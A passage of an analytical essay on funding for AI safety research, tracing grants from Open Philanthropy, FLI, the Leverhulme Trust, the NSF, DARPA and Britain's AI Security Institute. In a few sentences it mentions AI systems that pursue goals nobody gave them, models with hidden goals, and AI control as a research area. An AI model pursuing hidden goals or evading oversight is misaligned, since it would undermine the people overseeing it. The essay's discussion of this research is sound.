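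### How Open Philanthropy's list differs

The 2025 entries in Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants look quite different. They include $1,557,000 for the operating costs of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training; $140,382 for ML4Good's safety courses; $100,000 for a course at Berkeley on testing AI systems for weaknesses; and $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy. Open Philanthropy's larger grants in 2023 included $6.9 million for Epoch, which measures trends in AI, and $2.6 million for interpretability research at EleutherAI. Most of this money goes to research by specialists or to training new ones.

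Both organisations have tried to influence governments: roughly speaking, Open Philanthropy by placing knowledgeable people near officials, and FLI by putting officials under public pressure. Open Philanthropy helped to create the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices. FLI lobbies under its own name. It spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, Bordelon reported, and its lobbyists helped to get rules on general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act.

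Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who doubts that advanced AI is an existential threat, told Bordelon that she worried about these groups' influence on officials who don't understand the technology. She thought that the licences and limits on open models favoured by FLI could entrench the leading companies. Cumming replied that FLI's efforts were modest beside the technology industry's campaign against regulation. A critic like Mitchell probably cares little that one funder prefers fellowships and the other petitions, since both want governments to prepare for dangers she considers speculative.

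FLI gave away $34 million in 2024 and 2025 combined, for all purposes, which is about a sixth of what Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety alone since January 2024. FLI's money has added a second agenda to the field, but with far less research funding than the first.

### The pause letter and the AI companies

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In October 2025 FLI organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it.

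Open Philanthropy had long treated AI companies as places where safety-minded people could do some good. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In April 2023, a month after FLI's letter, Open Philanthropy gave $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which soon published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed that warning, which was easy for them to do because it didn't ask them to stop anything.

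The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI. The current version of its *Finances* names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" among these companies, although Musk paid for FLI's first grants.

FLI's own directors are less separate from the companies than FLI is. Tallinn has invested in both Anthropic and DeepMind. Krakovna, another founder, took a research job at DeepMind, and FLI's 2024 tax filing still listed her on the board. Some directors may believe, or may once have believed, that working with the companies was worthwhile, even if FLI refuses their money.

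### Whether the money or the disagreement came first

Some of the disagreement long predates Buterin's gift. When Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016, it had reservations about two of FLI's plans. One was a news operation, which it didn't think was very likely to improve press coverage. The other was a campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that made nuclear weapons. FLI hoped that increasing the stigma around these weapons would affect policy, but Open Philanthropy guessed that the link between stigma and policy was weak. It made the grant partly to find out whether FLI could do good work outside AI.

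FLI kept campaigning while it had little money. In 2018 it collected signatures from 244 organisations and 3,187 people for a pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. It also helped with a boycott of a Korean university that planned an AI weapons laboratory, worked with a California legislator on a resolution endorsing its AI principles, and brought African diplomats together to discuss a nuclear weapons ban. About three-quarters of its spending that year still went to AI research, because Musk had given his money for that purpose. The 2015 and 2018 grants may therefore be weak evidence of how FLI's founders would have spent unrestricted money.

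FLI's hostility towards AI companies seems to be new. Google DeepMind signed the 2018 weapons pledge, and FLI boasted that research leaders at Google DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI had endorsed its principles. The attitude did not change as soon as the money arrived. FLI received Buterin's coins in May 2021 and spent the next months setting up research grants and fellowships. It published the pause letter nearly two years later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the companies' progress obvious.

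Tallinn gave a reason in November 2023, on a podcast that Bordelon quotes. He said he had supported people who were "doing AI companies' homework" by researching safety for about a decade. He now thought that this research would not be ready in time, and planned to concentrate on regulation and perhaps on hiring lobbyists. He could have changed his mind about AI in this way without Buterin's gift.

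The most likely explanation is that FLI's founders always liked public campaigns more than Open Philanthropy did, and that rapid progress in AI led them to direct those campaigns against AI companies. The gift let FLI afford the campaigns without raising money from people who might have objected. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected any donors who replaced it to mostly share its values and priorities, and named effective altruists as an example. Such donors might have paid for a letter, which is cheap, but they seem unlikely to have paid for $5.8 million of marketing and communications in a single year.

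## The Leverhulme Trust and its Cambridge centre

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, one of Britain's largest private funders of research, awarded the University of Cambridge up to £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), to study the long-term effects of AI. That was about $15 million, 50% more than Musk's whole pledge to FLI. The Trust had no known connection with effective altruism, though several of the people who designed the centre did, and Nick Bostrom led one of its four sites.

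### A competition open to almost any subject

The soap manufacturer William Lever, the first Viscount Leverhulme, died in 1925 and left money for certain trade charities and for scholarships in research and education. The Trust that manages his bequest now funds work in nearly every academic discipline, and the Leverhulme Trust (2016) reported awards of £110 million for 2015. The Trust's Board and the universities that applied, rather than Lever himself, made the decisions that led to its funding of AI research.

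In a new competition for research centres, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) offered each winner up to £10 million over ten years for bold, "disruptive" research on a subject important to contemporary societies. Applicants chose the subject, and the trust expected each centre to draw on several disciplines. Each British university could lead only one bid.

Daniel Dewey of FHI had helped write the research priorities behind FLI's competition, but the Trust's call listed no topics, so nobody could have influenced it in that way. This also means that the Trust wasn't looking for research on AI. If nobody had proposed a centre on the subject, the money would have gone to another field, such as chemistry or archaeology.

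The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* gives more detailed rules for the second round. At least 75% of the money had to be spent on research staff, and the Trust paid no overheads, so the host university had to supply the offices. The Trust reviewed each centre partway through its grant and excluded studies of disease and disability. The 2015 rules were probably much the same, because Research Professional News found that even the fourth round closely resembled the earlier ones. If so, a centre receiving £1 million a year had to spend at least £750,000 on research staff, which is consistent with the ten or so postdoctoral posts CFI expected to create.

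CFI's £10 million was a fixed-term grant, though people sometimes mistakenly call it an endowment. The centre's first director, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, described its core funding in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* as a "10-year £10 million grant". CFI got up to £1 million a year, and because it opened in October 2016, it could expect the money to run out in about 2026. An endowment is capital that an institution invests so that it can live on the income. At a return of 4%, £10 million would produce £400,000 a year indefinitely.

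### One bid per university

Limiting each university to one bid moved much of the selection from the Trust to the universities. *Picking Winners* (2015), an article by a university research officer, describes how this worked at one unnamed institution. The Trust announced the scheme on 10 December 2014, and the research office gave academics a month and a half to send in three-page ideas. The academics found the guidelines hard to follow. A centre had to be so new that no equivalent existed anywhere in the world, but also realistic. When one academic asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, the office phoned the Trust, whose staff were surprised that anybody needed to ask. Ten groups submitted proposals. A panel from several faculties chose one, which was difficult because the subjects had little in common.

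If 30 universities did the same, their academics drew up 300 ideas, the Trust saw only 30 of them, and it made four awards. The process has since become more elaborate. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* describes an internal contest that began in August 2026, with an expression of interest, a pitching session, a full form and a panel, all before the Trust opens the round in February 2027.

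Cambridge must have made a similar choice in the first half of 2015, but it is unclear how many rivals the AI proposal had or who judged them. FLI's Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift were in the news that January, a few weeks after the Trust announced its scheme. Anyone at Cambridge comparing proposals that spring had probably read that Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried about AI. Musk's gift may therefore have helped to attract the Trust's money.

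The subject also suited the demand for novelty, because few institutes worked on it. FHI already did, which could have weakened Cambridge's claim to novelty, but it joined the Cambridge bid as a partner. The limit applied only to the university leading a bid, so FHI's participation didn't prevent Oxford from entering its own proposal.

The Board announced four winners at the end of 2015. Besides CFI, it chose a centre for forensic science at Dundee, one for the design of new materials at Liverpool and one for climate change mitigation at Sheffield. The four centres together could cost up to £40 million. The Board awarded £70 million at its last meeting of the year, so if it counted the centres' grants in full, they made up more than half of that total.

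This is some evidence that the case for studying advanced AI could convince outsiders. The Board compared it with work on many other subjects, including climate change, and chose to fund both AI and climate research. But the Board was also judging the applicants, who included two prominent AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Cambridge's Zoubin Ghahramani. Gordon Marshall, the Trust's director, described the four centres in terms that could have applied to any subject, telling Trinity College, Cambridge, for *Pioneering intelligent futures* that they were a vote of confidence in British researchers at a time when money for scholarship was short.

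Having a philosopher lead the bid may also have helped. When the Trust opened its second round, it hoped for more proposals that took the humanities and social sciences seriously, because many first-round proposals had approached their subjects mainly from the natural sciences. Of the four winners, only CFI had a director from the humanities. A Board with that preference might have been less interested in a laboratory of computer scientists working on alignment, however well argued the proposal.

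### The proposal from CSER

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), developed the proposal. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) credits both CSER and CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. Price thought a bid involving four universities and so many disciplines could not have succeeded without CRASSH.

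CSER had its own ties to the network. Price had founded it in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded FLI. By the time the Trust announced its award, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bostrom also jointly led the Oxford and Cambridge policy centre that FLI had funded that summer. CFI planned to work closely with that centre.

Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the grant in two slightly different versions. In the one for effective altruists, he thanked them for their financial and intellectual support of work on existential risk, and said this support had made a huge difference over the previous couple of years. He didn't say that they had paid for the bid. But if some of their money had supported CSER, the network had indirectly paid for some of the time spent writing the proposal.

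Ó hÉigeartaigh's other version, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), appeared on FLI's website and left out the thanks. In it, he wrote that CFI would have a "broader remit" than CSER's work on catastrophic risk and superintelligence, whereas he had told effective altruists that the remit would be only "slightly" broader. The difference may just be editing, or he may have wanted to reassure readers who cared most about superintelligence. Both versions put the safe long-term development of AI at the core of the new centre and took the Puerto Rico research priorities as its starting point.

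Price ran the centre at Cambridge, with Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led the Oxford site, Russell led Berkeley's, and Murray Shanahan, a specialist in cognitive robotics, led Imperial College London's. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom said the money would let FHI expand its research considerably. It is unclear how much FHI got. An equal four-way split would have given it £250,000 a year, but Cambridge housed the centre and presumably kept more than a quarter.

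So the network took part mainly as an applicant. A group with ties to it chose the subject, brought in Bostrom, and drew on an agenda that Dewey had helped write. People with no known ties to the network then decided whether the proposal deserved £10 million. It is unclear which experts, if any, they consulted about AI, and in 2015 many people who knew this subject well would have known Bostrom.

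### The first projects

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) organised its research into projects, each led by an academic. Its *Completed Projects* lists ten, two of which are nearly identical. Some may have started after 2016.

| Project | What it studied |
|---|---|
| Value alignment | How to prevent AI systems from accidentally acting against human values |
| Policy and responsible innovation | How researchers, companies and policymakers could build a culture of safety in the industry |
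| Horizon-scanning and road-mapping | Which breakthroughs in AI might come, and how they would affect society |
| Autonomous weapons | How governments could regulate them |
| Agents and persons | What kind of agent an AI system might be, and how it would change our idea of a person |
| Politics and democracy | Who would be accountable for AI, and what kind of politics could control it |
| Science, value and the future of intelligence | Which values scientists assume when they define and measure intelligence |
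| Augmented intelligence | How digital technology extends or weakens human thinking |
| Ethics of augmentation | Whether and how people should enhance their own intelligence |

The first three projects were close to what FHI and Open Philanthropy wanted from the field. The policy project even cited the open letter from Puerto Rico as evidence that companies could develop a strong safety culture. The weapons project was a partial match, since FLI had paid for similar work in 2015 but effective altruists had shown little interest in it. However, the Cambridge project's summary justified the subject partly by arguing that armies' interest in such weapons was a strong incentive to build high-level AI. This connected present-day weapons to the network's main concern, a link that a campaigner against the weapons might not have made.

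The other five projects had little to do with keeping advanced AI under control, at least as MIRI or Open Philanthropy understood it, though Agents and Persons came closest. MIRI was building mathematical models of idealised agents, whereas the Cambridge philosophers asked what we could learn about AI from familiar non-human agents, such as companies and nations. A company can own property, break promises and pursue profit in ways that none of its employees would choose, so it is a natural comparison for a machine with its own goals. The comparison wouldn't help anyone write a safer program in the short run.

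The number of projects in each group doesn't show where the money went, because one project could employ three researchers and another none. Most projects employed at least one researcher, according to Price.

Value alignment was the project closest to the network's agenda and the one for which Leverhulme's money mattered least. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), teams at FHI and at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley led it. Russell's centre opened in August 2016, two months before CFI. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, with $5,555,550. Open Philanthropy's later awards to FHI alone could exceed the Trust's grant for all four sites. Both teams would almost certainly have worked on alignment without the Trust. CFI's alignment papers and those Open Philanthropy paid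 for often came from the same researchers, which would explain any resemblance between them.

Other people from the network had roles in the early years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie led a research exercise for CFI from 2016 to 2019. He was also at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the *FHI Final Report* includes a photograph of him there with Bostrom and Toby Ord. Ó hÉigeartaigh became CFI's programme director as well as running CSER.

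Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the post of executive director "very influential" and told effective altruists and FLI's readers to expect a search for a world-class candidate. The University of Cambridge's *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016) announced in July that Stephen Cave had been chosen. Cave was a philosopher who had written for a general audience and had no known tie to the network. He is still at CFI ten years later, now as its academic director.

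### How the agenda changed

CFI's research moved away from the subjects in Ó hÉigeartaigh's announcement. Price's account of the centre, from a few years after it opened, still lists alignment among its technical subjects, along with fair and interpretable machine learning, and also mentions research on democracy and on the narratives people use to think about AI. At least three of the original project leaders, the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John and the political theorist David Runciman, finished in March 2020, which suggests that the centre reorganised at about that time.

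The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence later grouped its work into five programmes:

- "Kinds of intelligence" compares machines with people and other animals.
- "AI: Futures and responsibility" asks how the long-term development of AI can be safe and beneficial.
- "AI: Narratives and justice" studies how culture affects the way people see and build AI, and what that means for diversity and social justice.
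- "AI: Trust and society" is about the effects of today's systems on fairness, accountability and democracy.
- "AI: Innovation & Praxis" develops practical tools and methods, including for creative work.

Only the second of these has long-term safety as its main purpose. By 2025 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* listed among its subjects feminist AI, injustice that AI makes worse, consciousness, automated warfare and the natural environment. The centre's researchers included specialists in literature, design and media studies. Few of them would have qualified for FLI's second competition, which required a link to AGI.

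There was some continuity despite the change. Ó hÉigeartaigh had promised in 2015 to put CSER's concerns in a broader context, and the Trust had asked for a mixture of disciplines. AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of CFI and CSER, also kept the original concern alive. It looks for "long-lasting or extreme impacts" of AI and for policies that would work across many possible futures. Its *Futures and foresight* discusses frontier models, the most capable ones available, and their growing ability to act independently, carry out long tasks and help with AI research itself. These subjects would have been familiar to Open Philanthropy's staff from their own work.

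The Trust's hands-off approach made it easier for CFI to change direction. A researcher who depends on annual grants has to keep showing the funder what it wants to see. CFI had ten years of money, probably with one review along the way, from a funder with no view of its own about AI, so the people it hired could follow their interests. The studies of established scientists suggest that they would have done so to some extent anyway. A historian of literature who joins an AI centre, for example, will most likely study stories about AI.

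That makes CFI an awkward case for the network explanation. People with ties to the network wrote the proposal and held senior positions, but over time the centre spent much of its effort on questions that Open Philanthropy was not funding on any large scale. If these people had been as influential as the explanation implies, CFI would probably have stayed closer to superintelligence. A defender of the explanation could reply that Bostrom and Russell had better sources of money and little reason to fight over the Trust's. That is probably partly true, since Leverhulme's funding at Oxford and Berkeley was small compared with their other funding.

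### What the researchers produced

Two studies show how different CFI's work could be from alignment research, even when it dealt with the same machines.

Cave and his colleague Kanta Dihal studied stories about AI. *"Scary Robots"*, which they published with Kate Coughlan in 2019, reported a survey of a nationally representative sample of just over 1,000 people in Britain. Respondents said how excited or concerned they were by eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. The fears included people becoming obsolete and machines turning against them. Only two of the eight ideas, the hopes for longer lives and less work, caused more excitement than concern. Asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. Many felt they had no influence over how AI developed, often because they thought companies or governments would decide.

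Researchers at MIRI see a machine that escapes human control as a danger to prevent. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal were concerned with the effects of believing in that danger, because frightened people may reject useful technology or demand poor regulation. The two views are compatible, but the survey cannot show whether the fear is justified, and a funder who wanted to lower the risk itself would have had little reason to pay for it.

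The Animal-AI project came out of the work on kinds of intelligence. Psychologists have long tested animals by hiding food from them, and the project built a simulated arena in which an AI agent faces similar tests. In one test, food rolls behind a wall, and the agent has to remember that it is still there. In another, the agent must move away from food it can see in order to get around a barrier. The agent doesn't encounter the test problems in advance, so it can't succeed just by practising them.

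Voudouris and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave a selection of these tests to 52 children aged six to ten and to 30 AI agents, including the two best entries from a 2019 competition. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were much better at making detours and remembering hidden objects, and both groups did poorly at using tools. The agents were small systems that had learned by trial and error, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The method was meant to stay useful for longer than the result, because a test of particular abilities is a better guide to what a system will do in a new situation than a high score at chess.

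José Hernández-Orallo, a senior research fellow at CFI, helped develop Animal-AI. He had also won a grant for closely related work in FLI's second competition, so a comparison of the two funding routes should not count him as two independent discoveries.

CFI also tried to influence policy directly. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* says that the centre's research led the UK government to include AI governance in the work of its new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Universities have good reasons to exaggerate their influence, but Cora Govett, a deputy director in the government department responsible, supported the claim. She said that CFI, and Cave especially, gave her team critical help in making the case for the new body and "heavily shaped" its early programme. CFI's members also led one of four tracks at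 a United Nations summit on AI, where they concentrated on trust.

Open Philanthropy was trying to influence governments in the same years, mostly through people who worried about advanced AI. Cave advised the British government on a wider set of ethical problems, and may never have mentioned superintelligence to the policymakers he met, although the university's account doesn't describe his recommendations.

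### Other funders

The Trust encouraged its centres to raise money from other sources, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had said from the start that CFI would try to. Some of this money supported work further from the network's agenda. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funds *Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures*, a programme of the Universities of Cambridge and Bonn on social justice and environmental sustainability in the design of AI. *Principal research centers* names CFI as one of the two centres that run it. The British government's research funder has also paid for at least one fellow, Beryl Pong, whom the Centre for Science and Policy lists among CFI's members.

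People close to effective altruism certainly funded the partners at Berkeley and Oxford, but it is less clear whether their money paid for work at CFI in Cambridge. The best lead is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). After twelve advisers helped Tallinn distribute about $19.9 million that year, the fund calculated who would have received more if extra money had been available. A recipient at the University of Cambridge would have received a further $80,000 from an additional $5 million, or $140,000 from an additional $10 million.

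These were suggestions to other donors, so they don't show that anybody paid. It is also unclear which part of the university was meant to receive the money. It could plausibly have been the joint programme on futures and responsibility, or CSER, which Tallinn helped to found. Even $140,000 would be only about a tenth of what the Trust was giving CFI each year. If network money did reach CFI, it probably went to the programme that already resembled the network's agenda and helped it survive among the others.

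### When the ten years ended

Under its 2018 rules, the Trust does not normally fund a centre again after the first grant. Whether the centre continues is up to its researchers or its university. CFI therefore had to find other support before its Leverhulme money ran out, and Cambridge began to provide it several years in advance.

In November 2023 the university put CFI, CSER and a newer centre that develops AI, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, into an Institute for Technology and Humanity led by Cave. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* reported that CFI's master's course in AI ethics was in its fourth year and that a second master's course had just started. The students included lawyers, artists, journalists and senior people from large technology companies. Courses bring in fees and give a university a reason to keep academic staff it might otherwise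 let go when a grant ends.

Cambridge has since created academic posts at CFI with teaching duties. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced two new assistant professors there: Dorian Peters, who works on design for wellbeing, and Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology of moral decisions and the effects of AI on society. Caviola also co-wrote a book on the psychology of effective altruism, but his appointment isn't evidence that the effective altruist network chose or funded him.

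The centre's new executive director, Dr Rachel Adams, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which promotes inclusive and equitable approaches to AI (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Dr Rachel Adams*). That focus is much closer to CFI's later work on justice than to the 2015 agenda.

CFI was partly meant to extend the ideas of FHI, which ran CFI's Oxford site. FHI closed in April 2024, which is probably why Oxford is no longer a partner. Imperial and Berkeley remain partners.

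CFI was still active in summer 2026, when the Institute for Technology and Humanity reported that some of its members were on a European Union scientific panel. It is unclear how much of its income now comes from the university, fees, other grants or what is left of the Trust's £10 million. The University of Cambridge is asking philanthropists and companies for money in *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. It wants partners who share CFI's mission "to advance AI as a force for good". That description would fit Coefficient Giving, Stiftung Mercator or a company building the systems that CFI studies.

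## Government research agencies

Nick Bostrom's institute won public money in the same year as grants from FLI and the Leverhulme Trust. Governments took longer to set up their own AI safety programmes. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened one in 2023, with a quarter of the planned budget coming from Open Philanthropy. Britain now has two large programmes, run by separate agencies, and people from the effective altruist network have held senior roles at both agencies.

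### Bostrom's European grant

In August 2015 the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, awarded Bostrom €2 million, more than the $1.5 million FLI had just given his policy centre. The council's Advanced Grants go to established researchers who propose their own subjects, so the award did not depend on a call that favoured AI. Bostrom came from the effective altruist network, which had no other known role in the award.

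Bostrom wanted to replace the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid a possibly catastrophic activity until scientists understand the risk. He explained in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) that this advice fails when the research is itself dangerous, as some experiments in altering the climate might be. He also thought many of these decisions depend less on the remaining scientific questions than on moral ones, such as what people owe future generations. His team planned three case studies, on geoengineering, biotechnology that could be misused, and machine intelligence.

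AI was therefore only about a third of the project, but the whole project came from FHI's agenda. The ERC, a public funder presumably advised by scholars with no stake in effective altruism, paid Bostrom, the network's best-known thinker, to work on a problem he had framed himself. When Open Philanthropy explained its own grant to FHI, it listed the institute's other funders as FLI, the ERC, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. Of the three institutions, the ERC probably made the most independent choice, since an FHI researcher had helped run FLI's competition and Bostrom's colleagues at Cambridge had written the Leverhulme bid.

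### Stuart Russell and the NSF's letter

On 28 August 2015, eight weeks after FLI announced its grants, the NSF invited research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) listed five topics: measuring uncertainty about a system's performance, self-diagnosis, ensuring that a system behaves properly after deployment, self-inspection and repair, and changing a system's behaviour when it does something unexpected. A simple example would be a delivery robot that slows down when it notices that fog has made its camera unreliable.

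According to Open Philanthropy, Russell had argued for wording similar to that of FLI's call for proposals. Hector Munoz-Avila, one of two NSF programme directors handling enquiries about the letter, had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter on research priorities. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the grant competition had also prompted the contact. It concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence than it had expected over calls for proposals from the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

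It is unclear how much of Russell's wording the NSF used. Two of the NSF's concerns, that systems should "behave as intended" and that some might modify themselves after deployment, fit the priorities he had helped write for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). But Thomas Dietterich's FLI project also concerned learning systems that, in FLI's description, "self-diagnose" when they can't cope with a new situation. The NSF cited growing interest among the researchers it already funded. If the network influenced the letter, it probably did so indirectly, through the priorities that Russell and FHI's Daniel Dewey had worked on together.

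The letter came with no new money. Proposals had to compete with everything else submitted to the NSF's Robust Intelligence programme, and the NSF warned that it might return any that didn't fit the programme's existing rules. The letter could still have changed what people proposed, since the Swedish study of targeted calls found that even rejected applicants moved towards a call's subject. In January FLI had expected the NSF to turn down most projects on these questions, but by the end of August the NSF was explicitly inviting some of them.

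Open Philanthropy also thought that a DARPA programme on "explainable artificial intelligence" might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but it had no specific information about a connection. DARPA had an obvious reason of its own to fund the subject, since intelligence analysts need to know what prompted a machine's warning before they act on it.

### The NSF programme that Open Philanthropy helped pay for

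In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which is part of the network, gave the NSF $5 million towards a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the NSF decided who received the money. This reversed the arrangement of 2015, when people from the network helped to distribute an outside donor's money.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on LessWrong, reported that the call followed a year of negotiation and described Open Philanthropy's support as essential. The effective altruist network therefore probably had considerable influence over whether the programme existed.

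Parts of the call also match the network's concerns. The NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted researchers to prevent, which is close to the worry in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It invited methods for working out the internal logic of trained models and excluded projects that would increase safety mainly by improving standard measures such as accuracy.

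According to the LessWrong post, that exclusion covered research likely to make AI much more capable, which many people in the network don't want to fund because it could bring dangerous systems sooner. One reader thought the NSF had ruled out only projects that make a system safer by improving its performance on ordinary tests. By that reading, a tool for understanding how models work could still qualify, even if it turned out to be more useful for building stronger models than for making them safe. The reader was probably right, since the NSF didn't mention the risk of speeding up AI.

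The NSF appointed the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal, and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had no part in the selection, but they could observe the process, read reviews without the reviewers' names and receive progress reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. These rules were much stricter than FLI's in 2015, when Open Philanthropy's adviser sat on the panel.

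The application rules may have influenced which research was funded as much as the reviewers did. Every team had to define safety precisely for a whole system, state its assumptions about the system's surroundings, and test its methods by simulation, prototyping and use on real systems. Engineers who work on robots or power grids do this routinely. MIRI studied idealised agents that nobody could yet build, so it would have had difficulty meeting the testing requirement.

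The NSF announced 11 awards from the first round, worth $10.9 million:

| Subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, robots and other autonomous systems | 4 | Princeton; Virginia; Illinois with South Carolina; Nebraska with Augusta |
| Safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards | 2 | Pennsylvania; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State |
| Coping with unfamiliar data or surroundings | 2 | Wisconsin; Pennsylvania with Berkeley |
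| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech with Berkeley |

The Virginia team planned to search for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then correct the software so that those failures would not recur. The Harvard team wanted mathematical assurance that generative systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. Its project was the only one whose title mentioned the long term. In December 2023, Mallon reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory took part in two of the 11 projects.

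The network paid for about a quarter of the programme, but only two of the 11 projects were specifically about the kind of system that most worried people in the network in 2023. The subjects reflected the interests of the NSF's usual applicants and reviewers more than the donor's main fear. Open Philanthropy may have wanted a broad call, however. It had supported FLI's competition mainly to bring more researchers into the field, and the NSF programme's average award of almost $1 million, nearly three times FLI's largest project grant in 2015, was enough to interest a busy laboratory.

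When Open Philanthropy wrote a call by itself, it put misalignment first. Its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* described the danger as systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people". This is a different problem from a self-driving car misreading an unusual junction.

### AI Forge

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control (ways to oversee AI systems and limit the harm they can do) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA runs the resulting programme, AI Forge, with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

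DARPA drew the programme's research questions partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies (DARPA, 2026). More than fifteen chief AI officers from the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government also attended, according to DARPA's request for information. University teams will lead the projects, which will last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. A forum of companies, universities and government agencies will identify, fund and manage them.

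Companies helped to set the questions and will have some say in the grants. The network's ideas could enter through them, because the leading companies employ many people who have worked in AI safety. But DARPA would have been interested without the network. NSF's *AI Forge* says the aim is AI that operators can understand and that stays secure "in contested environments", a military term for places where an adversary is trying to defeat you.

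The funder's purpose is easiest to see in adversarial robustness, the security of AI systems against attackers. The NSF had excluded this subject from its 2023 programme, but it is one of AI Forge's three. The purpose is less clear in interpretability. Open Philanthropy might value a method for reading a model's internal states because it could reveal a hidden goal, but the method could also show the military whether a targeting system is reliable, so both funders could easily support the same researcher.

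### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a British government body that tests advanced models. Its first grants, the Systemic Safety Grants, had little to do with alignment. They supported 20 projects on what could go wrong as banks, hospitals and energy networks come to depend on AI. In March 2025 the institute opened a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as misuse, cyberattacks and protecting AI systems from manipulation. In *Grants*, the institute asked applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", a condition familiar to FLI and Open Philanthropy.

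The institute started its much larger Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, or about $36 million. The British government leads the project, but others also fund it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several smaller funds among the other backers, but does not list Open Philanthropy.

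UK AISI received more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. Outside experts and a moderation board then considered full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. About 94% of the rejections came before the full-proposal stage.

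According to the guidance in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, each shortlisted team also spent four weeks revising its plans with a "research sponsor" from the institute before submitting a full proposal. The timetable allowed one week for sorting the initial applications. Staff must have had little time to debate each one, so their existing views about what alignment research should look like probably had a strong influence on their choices.

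Those views matter because some senior people at the institute came from the network. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance at FHI and then at OpenAI. UK AISI says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. That description doesn't show how many of them had ties to the network, because Oxford housed FHI but is also one of the largest employers of scientists in Britain.

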